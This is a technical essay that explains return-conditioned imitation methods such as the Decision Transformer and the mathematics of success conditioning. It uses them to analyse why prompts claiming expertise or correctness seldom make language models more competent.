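# When Conditioning a Language Model on Claimed Success Fails to Elicit Competent Behavior

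## Background: agents told what result to reach, and prompts that claim success

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to each token given the ones before it. To produce new text, the software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The user's opening words, called the prompt, condition everything after them, so the model continues with text that was likely to follow such words in the training text.

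People try to get better work from a language model by writing in the prompt that the model is a leading biologist, that the answer below is correct, or that somebody has already solved the problem. They hope competent work will follow because it tends to follow such sentences. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, have built agents on nearly the same idea, but they use a number instead of a phrase to tell the agent what result to reach. Because the number has an exact meaning, the researchers could work out mathematically when the idea works and when it fails.

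### Agents that take the result as an input

An agent in reinforcement learning observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. The total reward over the episode is the return, and a rule for picking actions is a policy. Most methods estimate the return each action will bring and favor actions with high estimates. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the return an input and the action the output. The agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and learns to produce actions that carry it out.

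Training examples for an agent told what result to reach are easy to collect, since any past behavior demonstrates how to get the result it got. An agent that acted poorly for fifty steps and earned 3 points has shown one way to earn 3 points in fifty steps. Schmidhuber labels every stretch of a run this way after the fact, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their definition makes plain what the agent learns. When states and actions are finite in number, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, given a desired return $d^r$ over the next $d^h$ steps, is a ratio of counts:

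$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

The denominator counts the logged stretches that started in $s$, lasted $d^h$ steps and earned exactly $d^r$, and the numerator counts how many of those began with action $a$. The paper's toy world has four states. From the start, action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to a state where the next action loses 1 point, while action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode. A command for 2 points in one step gives $a_1$. A command for 1 point in one step gives $a_2$, but a command for 1 point in two steps gives $a_1$, because 2 − 1 = 1. A command for 3 points matches nothing in the log, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

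If a neural network replaces the table, it will still output an action when given a command for 3 points, by generalizing from the commands it has seen. Srivastava and colleagues want this ability. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a harder hit sends the ball faster. Generalizing is reasonable in that case, but in the toy world no action earns 3 points.

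"Return-conditioned imitation" can describe any method in which a model learns to predict actions from the situation and the return that followed, and is then asked for a high return at test time. The requested return is the target return, and the mix of policies that produced the training data is the behavior policy.

The best-known member of the family is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses the network architecture behind the GPT language models. For each time step, its log contains the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode), the state, and the action. In training, the network receives the last several steps and predicts the logged action, whether or not that action was good. At test time, a user enters a target return, such as 1 for success, and the starting state. The network outputs an action, the environment produces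 a reward and a new state, the software subtracts the reward from the target, and the loop repeats.

This procedure never searches for the best action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore places the method closer to behavior cloning, which copies logged actions, than to standard reinforcement learning, and adds that the model inherits the limits of its dataset. Chen and colleagues checked how much of their result could be explained by copying. On simulated robot tasks where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, imitation of the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7, and imitation of all the data averaged 39.5. So with plentiful data, asking for a high return is much the same as copying the episodes that went well. With scarce data, the two methods performed differently. On the Atari game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and imitation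 of the best tenth scored 28.5, a gap Chen and colleagues attribute to what the network learns from the mediocre episodes. The idealized form of this copying is success conditioning, which means acting as the behavior policy did in the episodes that succeeded.

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) observed the copying directly in *RvS*. They trained a simpler return-conditioned network on data from one middling policy and one expert policy for a simulated walking robot, and varied the target return. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network could reproduce either policy in its data but nothing in between, and a user would not have guessed which target produced expert behavior.

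### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce their method with the task of finding the shortest path to a goal on a fixed graph of 20 nodes with one-way connections. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert demonstrations. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every node except the goal, where it gets 0, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps the walk still needed to reach the goal. After training on these walks, the network generates paths whose lengths closely match the shortest possible ones.

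Some of the random walks that passed through a node reached the goal three steps later, so they must have left the node by a useful connection. Asking the network for "three steps to go" picks out those walks, asking for "two steps to go" at the next node does the same, and so on to the goal. The return labels thus identify the good moves that random walks make by chance. The network can also join pieces of different walks, as 15.8% of its paths did not appear in full in the training data.

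The puzzle is an easy case, though. Moves on the graph always succeed, so a path is never short because of a lucky outcome. The graph is also small enough that random walks often find short paths, and nobody has to enter a target. The network predicts returns as well as actions, and Chen and colleagues multiply its predicted probability for each path length $k$ by $(T+1-k)^{10}$, where $T$ is the maximum length of a walk, here ten. This factor is about 3.8 times as large for a three-step path as for a four-step path, but a length to which the network assigns almost no probability from the current node remains unlikely. The target therefore adjusts to what is attainable according to the data. Chen and colleagues did not use this method in their other experiments, where a person had to choose the target.

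Random data was also enough in the Key-to-Door task, in which the agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random behavior succeeds 3.1% of the time. A Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random episodes, and 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000.

Random training data was not enough for walking robots. Emmons and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on three of them, scoring it on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. It averaged 3.9 when trained on random movements and 100.8 when half the data came from an expert. A random walker on a 20-node graph sometimes reaches the goal quickly, but a robot that moves its legs at random almost never walks, so its data contains almost no successful episodes for a target return to select. Conditioning on success can draw out competence that is rare in the data,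 but it can do little when that competence is absent.

### From target returns to prompts

When Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, they described the target return as a way to choose which level of skill to query, "acting as a prompt for generation". The essayist Gwern, in *gpt 2 preference learning*, judged the approach closer to prompt programming than to traditional reinforcement learning, and compared it to adding "tl;dr" to a passage to get a summary. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay from the AI safety community, compares it to an image model that, when asked for a cat, produces an image that people would caption "cat". The essay describes a Decision Transformer as an agent built on that principle. Another essay, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, proposes a more ambitious use. It argues that a model of human text already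 contains the information needed to imitate a skilled alignment researcher, and that the remaining work is to extract it.

The agent's log of states and actions corresponds to a language model's training text. The logged return corresponds to any signs of quality that accompany the text, such as the author's credentials, the journal's name, or a remark that the code passed its tests. The statement "an expert wrote this" in a prompt corresponds to the target return.

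The important difference between the two cases is how their labels were produced. A program computed the agent's labels by adding up the rewards in each episode, so an episode labeled 90 did earn 90. In ordinary text, the labels are claims by people, who write "here is the correct solution" above both correct and wrong solutions, and nobody checked these claims in the training data.

The two cases differ in how the label came about, not in whether it is a number or a phrase. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes return-conditioned imitation in a language model. It scores each reply in the training data, sorts the scores into bins, gives each bin its own token, and fine-tunes the model conditioned on that token. At test time, the token for the top bin goes into the prompt. Both this token and the phrase "this answer is excellent" are text, but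 the token accompanied only high-scoring replies during training, while the phrase was never tied to scores in this way.

A smaller difference is that the Decision Transformer's target shrinks as rewards come in, so it reflects what has happened so far, whereas a claim of success at the top of a prompt stays the same even when the work below it has visibly gone wrong.

### Base models and post-trained models

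How well the analogy fits also depends on the model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it treats a prompt as the opening of a document. A line crediting the document to an expert shifts the model's predictions toward documents that contain such lines. This is very close to return-conditioned imitation. In both cases, a network has learned from recorded data what tends to come next, and the user picks a condition under which good behavior ought to be common.

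Almost every model that the public uses is post-trained, meaning that its developers trained a base model further to follow instructions, please human raters, or solve tasks that a program can check. In the version with raters, as Gwern describes it, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model.

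After post-training, a model's output is no longer simply a prediction of how a document would continue. Training has already pushed the model toward answers that raters and checkers reward, even without a special phrase in the prompt, so a claim of expertise has less to add. For a base model, the claim is evidence about the document, but for a post-trained model it is part of a user's message, and its effect depends on how post-training handled similar messages. The mathematics of return-conditioned imitation therefore applies fairly directly to base models, but for post-trained models it is better treated as a source of hypotheses.

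### Three kinds of prompt

Expert personas assign the model an identity, as in "You are an expert in biology". In reinforcement learning terms, a persona is a claim about the behavior policy (who is acting), not about how well this particular episode goes. Experts make mistakes, and a model could accurately predict those mistakes.

Claims about output quality are claims that the work is, or will be, correct or excellent, such as "The following proof is complete and free of errors." These are the closest counterpart to a target return because they describe the result itself.

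Some prompts describe the problem as solvable. A user may write that a puzzle has an answer, or that another team has already proved the theorem. The equivalent for an agent would be telling it that a high return is reachable from its present state. A true claim of this kind can help in a way that flattery cannot, because anyone who knows that a statement is provable can stop looking for counterexamples.

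"Success claim" is a convenient term for the last two kinds together, with personas kept separate.

Even with measured labels, performance depends heavily on the choice of condition. Emmons and colleagues tested networks controlling a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Networks given the coordinates of the goal averaged 53.5, while those given a target reward averaged 25.6. On a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the corresponding scores were 54.0 and 1.0. Emmons and colleagues suspect that a location helps the network generalize in a way that a score alone does not. The equivalent prompt would describe what a correct answer must satisfy instead of just saying that the answer is correct, although results from a maze robot are weak evidence for that advice.

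### How conditioning on success can fail

Conditioning on a good result can go wrong in at least four ways.

- If the actions that the behavior policy happens to choose make little difference to the chance of success, then its successful episodes look much like its other episodes, and reweighting toward them changes little.
- Where chance decides outcomes, the successful episodes include bad gambles that paid off, which is the trouble that *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) has in its title.
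- A claim of success in ordinary text may come from a writer no more reliable than the rest, and it then carries almost no information about the quality of what follows.
- A target far above anything in the data matches no logged episode and leaves the network to guess, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users of the Decision Transformer generally set the target above the theoretical maximum even though an excessive one makes performance worse.

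## How much conditioning on success can change behavior

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the exact effect of conditioning an agent on a result. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behavior policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the result the agent conditions on. Then

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

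Conditioning on a result multiplies the probability of each action by the chance of the result after that action, divided by the overall chance of the result from that state. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this as the policy that return-conditioned imitation would learn from unlimited data. This formula is the ratio of counts from upside-down reinforcement learning, with probabilities in place of counts.

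The fraction on the right multiplies the action's original probability. If success is twice as likely after an action as it is from the state overall, conditioning on success doubles that action's probability. If success is equally likely after every action, conditioning changes nothing. An action that the behavior policy never takes still has probability zero.

### Two nearly equal options

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what this rule achieves when the result is either success or failure. His simplest example is a single choice between two options. Option 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and option 2 with probability 0.505. The behavior policy picks each half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

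Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of option 1 by 0.495/0.5 and that of option 2 by 0.505/0.5. The new policy picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always picking option 2 would have raised the success rate by 0.005, a hundred times as much.

The calculation uses the exact probabilities, so the problem is not a lack of data. With enough data, a program that estimated the two success rates and took the better option would easily find the best policy. Success conditioning instead picks each option in proportion to how often it appears among the successes, and here the mix of options is almost the same among the successes as among the failures.

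### Improvement equals change

Russo measures how much the choice of action matters with a quantity he calls action-influence. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the chance of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the behavior policy, and $V(s)$ for the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that the behavior policy takes. Action-influence is the squared coefficient of variation of $Q$:

$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

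In the two-option example the standard deviation is 0.005 and the average is 0.5, so the action-influence is 0.01² = 0.0001.

Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state: action-influence, the relative advantage, and the $\chi^2$ divergence between the new and old policies. The relative advantage is the expected gain, as a fraction of $V(s)$, from using the new policy for the current choice and the old policy for all later ones. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures the size of the policy change. It is the squared relative change in each action's probability, averaged over the old policy.

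The proof is short. Under the reweighting rule, an action's probability changes by the relative amount $(Q - V)/V$. The average square of this is the $\chi^2$ divergence, and it is also the variance of $Q$ divided by $V^2$, which is action-influence. The relative advantage comes to the same thing:

$$\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\cdot\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)} = I(s)$$

The example agrees, since 0.00005 is 0.0001 of 0.5.

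So success conditioning never changes behavior by more than the improvement justifies. When it fails, it leaves the policy nearly unchanged. Anyone with access to the original and conditioned policies can also estimate the improvement by comparing their action probabilities at the states that successful episodes pass through, without running new episodes or labeling outcomes.

The same algebra shows that success conditioning is a trust-region method. Data from one policy is reliable only for evaluating similar policies, so many reinforcement learning algorithms maximize improvement within a limited distance of the current policy, called the trust region. Russo's main theorem is that success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this kind, without the user setting one up. It maximizes the first-order improvement, an estimate that assumes the new policy will visit the same states as the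 old one. The constraint caps the total $\chi^2$ change, with each state weighted by how often successful episodes visit it, and the cap equals the total action-influence under the same weights. Users of the popular trust-region algorithms TRPO and PPO choose how far the policy may move, but in success conditioning the data determine this distance, so the user cannot increase it.

Russo shows that the actual chance of success, as well as its first-order estimate, rises from every state by at least the fraction $I(s)$, which is never negative. The rise can be larger because the new policy also chooses better at later states.

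This guarantee compares the new policy only with the behavior that produced the data, so the new policy can still be worse than one the agent already had. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that starts with a separate policy for each of several tasks. Pooling the logs from all the tasks mixes in actions meant for other tasks, and the reweighting from conditioning on the outcome may not make up for that. In the paper's two-task example, the final policies get about 13% less reward than the ones the agent started with. For a language model, the question is part of the state, so exact conditioning on success would keep the task fixed, and the guarantee would hold relative to the model's ordinary answers to that question.

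### A good approach that is rare

People who write "you are an expert" usually hope to elicit a much better approach that they suspect the model can use but seldom does. Suppose that a good approach turns up 1% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time, while everything else succeeds 30% of the time. Overall success is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 30.6%.

Conditioning on success multiplies the use of the good approach by 0.9/0.306, or about 2.9, which raises it from 1% to 2.9%. Overall success rises from 30.6% to 31.8%, only 2% of the way to the good approach's 90%, even though that approach is three times as reliable as the rest.

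The gain was small because the good approach was rare and the ordinary approaches succeeded often enough to supply 97% of the successes. A policy that copies successes therefore mostly copies the ordinary approaches. If those had never succeeded, overall success would have been 0.9%, the multiplier would have been 100, and conditioning would have raised the use of the good approach from 1% to 100%, even though it was just as rare. The trust region would have widened to match, with an action-influence of 99 instead of 0.04.

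Each time the agent collects new episodes with its improved policy and conditions on success again, the odds in favor of the good approach triple.

| Rounds of conditioning | Use of the good approach | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 89.1% |

With the two nearly equal options, it would take 230 rounds for the better one to reach 99% of the choices. Russo did not determine where repetition leads in general, but suspected that it might stall. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, it does not stall. The success rate never falls from one round to the next, and it converges to the best rate achievable with actions the original policy already used. For a single decision, the number of rounds depends mainly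 on the ratio between the best success rate and the next best, which is 1.02 for the two nearly equal options and 3 in the other example.

A sentence in a prompt that claims success can have at most the effect of one round of success conditioning. Repeating the sentence adds nothing, because conditioning again on the same event changes nothing. Further rounds require new episodes and new training, which developers already do. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is success conditioning with fresh data after every small step, and a model post-trained on checked tasks has been through many such steps. Where those steps have already made the model settle on one way of acting, its behavior varies little, so another round can't change it much.

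### Why text is different

In both examples, the agent makes one choice and chance determines the rest. When a language model writes, however, no outside chance is involved. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action just adds that token to the text. If a checker then passes or fails the finished text by a fixed rule, the result depends only on the tokens the model chose.

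This has a striking consequence, which is a derivation from Russo's setup and not one of his theorems. Let $V$ of a partial text be the chance that the model, continuing as usual, will end with a text that passes. Exact success conditioning multiplies the probability of each token by $V$ after the token divided by $V$ before it. Over a whole text $y$ these ratios cancel, except for the first denominator and the last numerator:

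$$P(y \mid \text{success}) = \beta(y)\,\frac{R(y)}{V(\text{prompt})}$$

Here $\beta(y)$ is the probability that the model would write $y$ without conditioning, and $R(y)$ is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it does not. Every failing text gets probability zero. **Exact conditioning at every token would therefore succeed every time**, however weak the model, as long as it had some chance of success without conditioning.

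The second example can be read as a model picking an approach and then writing out a solution, where the 90% and 30% success rates reflect mistakes it may make along the way. Under exact conditioning, the model still picks the good approach only 2.9% of the time, but it succeeds 100% of the time because it also avoids every later mistake. The choice of approach contributes 1.2 percentage points of the total 69.4-point gain, and the later choices contribute the other 68.2. A prompt that shifted the opening of an answer but not the later choices would gain only the 1.2 points.

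In practice, text can be conditioned exactly on success by brute force, which means drawing complete answers, running a checker on each, and keeping the first one that passes. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this samples from the right distribution, but requires more drafts as success becomes rarer. It takes about 3.3 drafts on average at a success rate of 30.6%, and a million at a rate of one in a million. It also requires a checker, which a person doesn't supply by only typing "this answer is correct".

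Outputs conditioned on success are also no better than the check that defines success. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of one small model's correct answers to competition mathematics problems showed no progress until the very end, a pattern they link to lucky guesses. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Conditioning on a correct final answer would keep these answers.

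### Words about success are not success

A prompt falls short of exact conditioning on success for two reasons, and the simpler is that it conditions the model only on the prompt's words. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, note that a language model conditions exactly on any fixed opening. But if the opening is "The following proof is complete and free of errors", the model conditions on the presence of that sentence, while the proof's correctness depends on text that has not been written yet.

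*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a model trained on answers paired with comments. The target is the old probability of an answer times the probability that the answer would draw the given comment. If the comment is praise, the multiplier is larger for answers that are more likely to earn praise. This matches conditioning on success only to the extent that praise follows correct work, and readers also praise answers that are confident or well laid out.

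### Choosing the right token requires foresight

Even if the words did mean success and the model treated them that way, it would still have to compute the multiplier for each possible next token, which depends on how likely that token is to lead to a correct finish. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) describes this calculation as a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens left to generate, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations.

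Pachet and Roy prove that we should not expect a fast general method for conditioning a model exactly on a property of its output, even a property much simpler than correctness, such as length. They construct a model that writes random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula, then stops if the values satisfy the formula and otherwise adds one more symbol. Each next-token probability is easy to compute. But the chance that the text has the shorter length equals the fraction of all assignments that satisfy the formula, so a program that could condition exactly on that length could count the formula's solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, and nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem. This is a worst case, and ordinary text can be easier, but Pachet and Roy connect the result with the fact that models asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables often miss by one.

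Telling a model that its proof is correct does not give it the ability to prove a hard theorem. Whether to start by induction or by contradiction, for example, depends on which approach leads to a proof. A model that could identify, at every token, which continuations still lead to a proof would already be able to prove the theorem.

*FUDGE* (2021) approximates conditioning on an attribute of the finished text. It trains a separate classifier to predict, from a partial text, whether the finished text will have the attribute, and multiplies the model's token probabilities by the prediction. In one example, steering toward the topic of space, the system writes "mysterious ship" because those words lead easily to a mention of Earth. Topic is much easier to predict from a partial text than correctness.

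The model also has to foresee the effect of a token before writing it. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reward depends on how many 1s a string of 0s and 1s contains, and the estimate of future reward is perfect except that it lags by one token. Every candidate for the next token then gets the same multiplier, so the guided model writes as it would without guidance. A model that recognizes a wrong step only after writing it has the same problem. It can still recover by going back, which is why Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that sometimes deletes tokens.

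### Where the decisive tokens are

The reweighting can change behavior most at tokens where the choice greatly affects the chance of success. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tokens in 1,610 solutions to mathematics problems from seven fairly small models. At each token position, the model continued the solution 64 times to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. The estimate dropped by at least 18 percentage points at 709 tokens. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged. In that model's failed solutions to grade-school problems, new continuations were correct 60% of the time when started just before the first token with such a drop, and 23% when started just after it.

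Some of the 709 drops are doubtful. Ko and colleagues report that 22% of the drops for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48% for Qwen3-8B, occur at tokens the model chose with more than 99% probability. A real drop of 18 points is impossible there, because the chance of success before a token is an average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing a token with 99% of the probability can therefore lower the chance of success by at most one point. These drops are probably noise from estimating with 64 samples, which would also help explain why training against them brought smaller gains than training against the others. A large real drop can occur only where the model gave substantial probability to other tokens, and success conditioning requires this too.

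Bachmann and colleagues ran a similar analysis to look for rises in the chance of success. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of correct solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, contained a sharp jump within a few tokens. They conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. They also prove that the chance of success rises on average along correct solutions. Russo's identity implies this too, because the next token in correct solutions follows the success-conditioned policy, so the expected relative rise at each token equals the action-influence. But the chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of individual correct solutions.

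A prompt can help at such steps if it contains the step. Bachmann and colleagues conditioned weaker models on the beginning of a stronger model's solution, so the prompt already contained part of the work. As little as 20% of the solution let the weaker models solve problems they had previously failed.

### How much foresight models have

A language model's internal activations contain some information about whether it will answer a question correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict a model's success from its activations after it had read the question but before it began to answer. They measured the probability that a classifier ranked a problem the model solved above one it failed, where 0.5 is guessing. On mathematics, this ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the researchers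 raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A nonlinear classifier recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76.

This is real foresight, but not quite the kind the multiplier needs. Knowing that a problem is hard gives an estimate of $V$ at the start. Choosing a token requires the *differences* in $Q$ between continuations, and a model could judge difficulty well without knowing which first step is right. The drop in predictability with longer reasoning is also consistent with the model finding out whether an approach works by trying it. In a Qwen3-4B solution that Ko and colleagues trace, the chance of success falls from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at a later one, then recovers to 80% after the model writes "But wait" and redoes its arithmetic.

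Partial foresight can be of little use over a long text. Russo bounds the drop in success rate when a trained network only approximates the success-conditioned policy. For text, the success rate differs from the ideal by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the network's excess prediction loss over a whole successful text. A total excess of 0.02 keeps the success rate within 10 percentage points of the ideal, which in a 1,000-token answer allows an average of 0.00002 per token. At 0.002 per token the total is 2, and the bound no longer restricts the success rate at all. Small errors at each token are therefore enough to remove the guarantee, though the network may still succeed. Some errors distort the output without lowering the success rate. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, where success means avoiding the letter c, a slight overestimate of the letter a makes the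 text overuse a, but the text still never contains a c.

### What this predicts about prompts

Exact conditioning on actual success cannot lower the success rate. If adding a claim of success to a prompt makes a model's answers worse by more than sampling noise, then either the claim stands for something other than success or the model approximates the conditioning badly. In the first case, the claim may favor text that sounds assured, and Russo shows that conditioning on a proxy for success can do harm when the proxy diverges from the real goal. In the second, the claim may be so unusual that the model predicts poorly after it.

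The identity between change and improvement gives a sharper test. Suppose a prompt shifts a model's probabilities at some decision by a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.2. If the model were conditioning on success, its chance of success at that point would rise by at least a fifth, say from 50% to 60%. If the wording of the answers changes that much but accuracy stays the same, the prompt has conditioned the model on something else, such as tone. Expert personas are a good candidate for this test because they visibly change how a model writes.

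## When good outcomes come from luck

Exact conditioning on success makes success more likely, but "success" here means only that the return reached the target. It doesn't reflect how bad the misses are or whether good decisions produced the hits. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba use a small gambling game to show that an agent conditioned this way can lose money no matter how much data it has.

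### A safe action and two gambles

The agent chooses once among three actions, and the behavior policy picks each a third of the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The small gamble gives 1 half the time and loses enough the other half that its average reward is −2.5. The large gamble averages about −5 and never gives exactly 1.

Suppose a user sets the target return to 1. Two thirds of the logged episodes that paid 1 used the safe action, and one third used the small gamble. An agent that imitates those episodes therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

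$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) = -0.17$$

More data would not help, because these are already the true proportions. The agent loses money on average even though one of its actions always pays exactly what the user asked for.

This result is consistent with the guarantee that success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. The conditioned agent gets a return of 1 more often than the behavior policy does (83% of episodes versus 50%), and the average return improves too, from about −2.2 to −0.17. But the agent still takes a bad bet a third of the time, because the episodes it imitates don't include the ones where that bet lost.

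### When an agent can reach a goal reliably

Among the episodes that returned 1, the small gamble wins every time. An agent that learns from them is learning to play a game that does not exist. Paster and colleagues prove that this distortion determines which goals an agent can reach reliably. Suppose the agent acts as the behavior policy did in the episodes that reached a goal $z$, and that the data contain some such episodes. The agent then reaches $z$ every time if and only if

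$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability among episodes that reached the goal. When the two are equal, knowing that the agent reached the goal gives no information about how the environment's random events turned out. After the small gamble, the probability of winning is 50% across all episodes and 100% among those that returned 1, so a return of 1 fails the condition.

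An earlier version of the theorem used only the latest state and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version requires the agent to remember the whole history.

A deterministic environment, such as the shortest-path puzzle, always meets the condition, because the history already fixes the next state. Paster and colleagues note that the usual test tasks, Atari games and simulated robots, are also deterministic or nearly so, which kept the problem hidden.

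### Replacing the return with an average

Their fix, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return from acting that way, rather than the return that episode happened to get. It works in three steps.

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training favors cluster labels that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes labels that help predict the environment's next state.
2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
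3. A return-conditioned agent trains on these averages as if they were the returns.

In the gambling game, a good clustering groups the episodes by action. The small gamble is then labeled −2.5 even in the episodes where it won, and a target of 1 selects only the safe action. In a deterministic game, no label can improve the prediction of the next state, so every episode can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return-conditioned imitation.

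Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. They tested all three on the gambling game and two harder games, Connect Four and 2048. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games come from a near-perfect player and half from a player who stacks pieces on the right, hoping the opponent won't block. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent earns a reward of 1 for building a tile worth 128. The best possible average is 1 in all three games.

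| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports the Decision Transformer's Connect Four score as 0.8 in its table but 0.2 (a 60% win rate) in its text. Both are well below ESPER's score. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million frames than with 5% of them.

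CQL's perfect score on the gambling game shows that the data were good enough. Any method that averages over wins and losses can learn that the gambles are bad. ESPER adds this averaging to a return-conditioned agent, but it needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

### Why rare targets magnify luck

Many environments are almost deterministic, with only an occasional fluke. For this case, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound that holds under three conditions, for episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

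- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the behavior policy's episodes earn exactly the target return.
- **Near determinism.** At every step, the reward and the next state follow a fixed rule, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The target shrinks by each reward as it arrives, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data, the agent's average return then falls short of the target by at most

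$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If nothing is random ($\epsilon = 0$) and the target is the best achievable return, the agent acts optimally as long as that return occurs in the data. Even a little randomness can greatly weaken this guarantee. Suppose episodes last ten steps, so the highest possible return is 10, and one step in a thousand departs from its usual outcome. If a tenth of the episodes earn the target, the agent's shortfall is at most 1.2. If a hundredth do, the bound rises to 10.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

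The $1/\alpha$ appears because flukes make up a larger share of the successes when successes are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 reaches the target by a fluke. If half of all episodes reach it, flukes are 0.2% of the successes, and imitating them does little harm. If only one episode in 500 reaches it, half of the successes are flukes. Raising the target excludes episodes that reached only the lower target through skill, but can keep the flukes.

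Brandfonbrener and colleagues give small examples in which the loss is close to the worst the bound allows. In one of them, with $\epsilon$ set to 1%, a steady action always returns 0.99, while a risky action returns 1 with a 1% chance and 0 otherwise. The behavior policy picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. Only the risky action can return 1, so an agent with a target of 1 always takes it and averages 0.01. With a target of 0.99, the agent would always take the steady action.

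Sometimes no target produces competent behavior. In another of their examples, the behavior policy takes a good action 1% of the time and a poor action the other 99%. The good action succeeds 99% of the time and the poor one 1%. Skilled and lucky successes are therefore equally common, so an agent conditioned on success picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of episodes. The behavior policy succeeds in only 2%, but an agent that compared the two actions' success rates would always choose the good one and succeed in 99%.

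### How high to set the bar

In the long-shot example, the user wanted a high average return. Conditioning raised the chance of earning exactly 1 from 0.5% to 1%, but it lowered the average return from 0.5 to 0.01. Russo traces such failures to a mismatch between the event the agent conditions on and the user's objective.

Russo also describes a way of labeling episodes that removes the mismatch. It rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its return. An episode that earned 0.99 nearly always counts as a success, and the success rate equals the average return. With these labels, the agent in the long-shot example would pick the steady action 99% of the time and earn an average return of 0.98.

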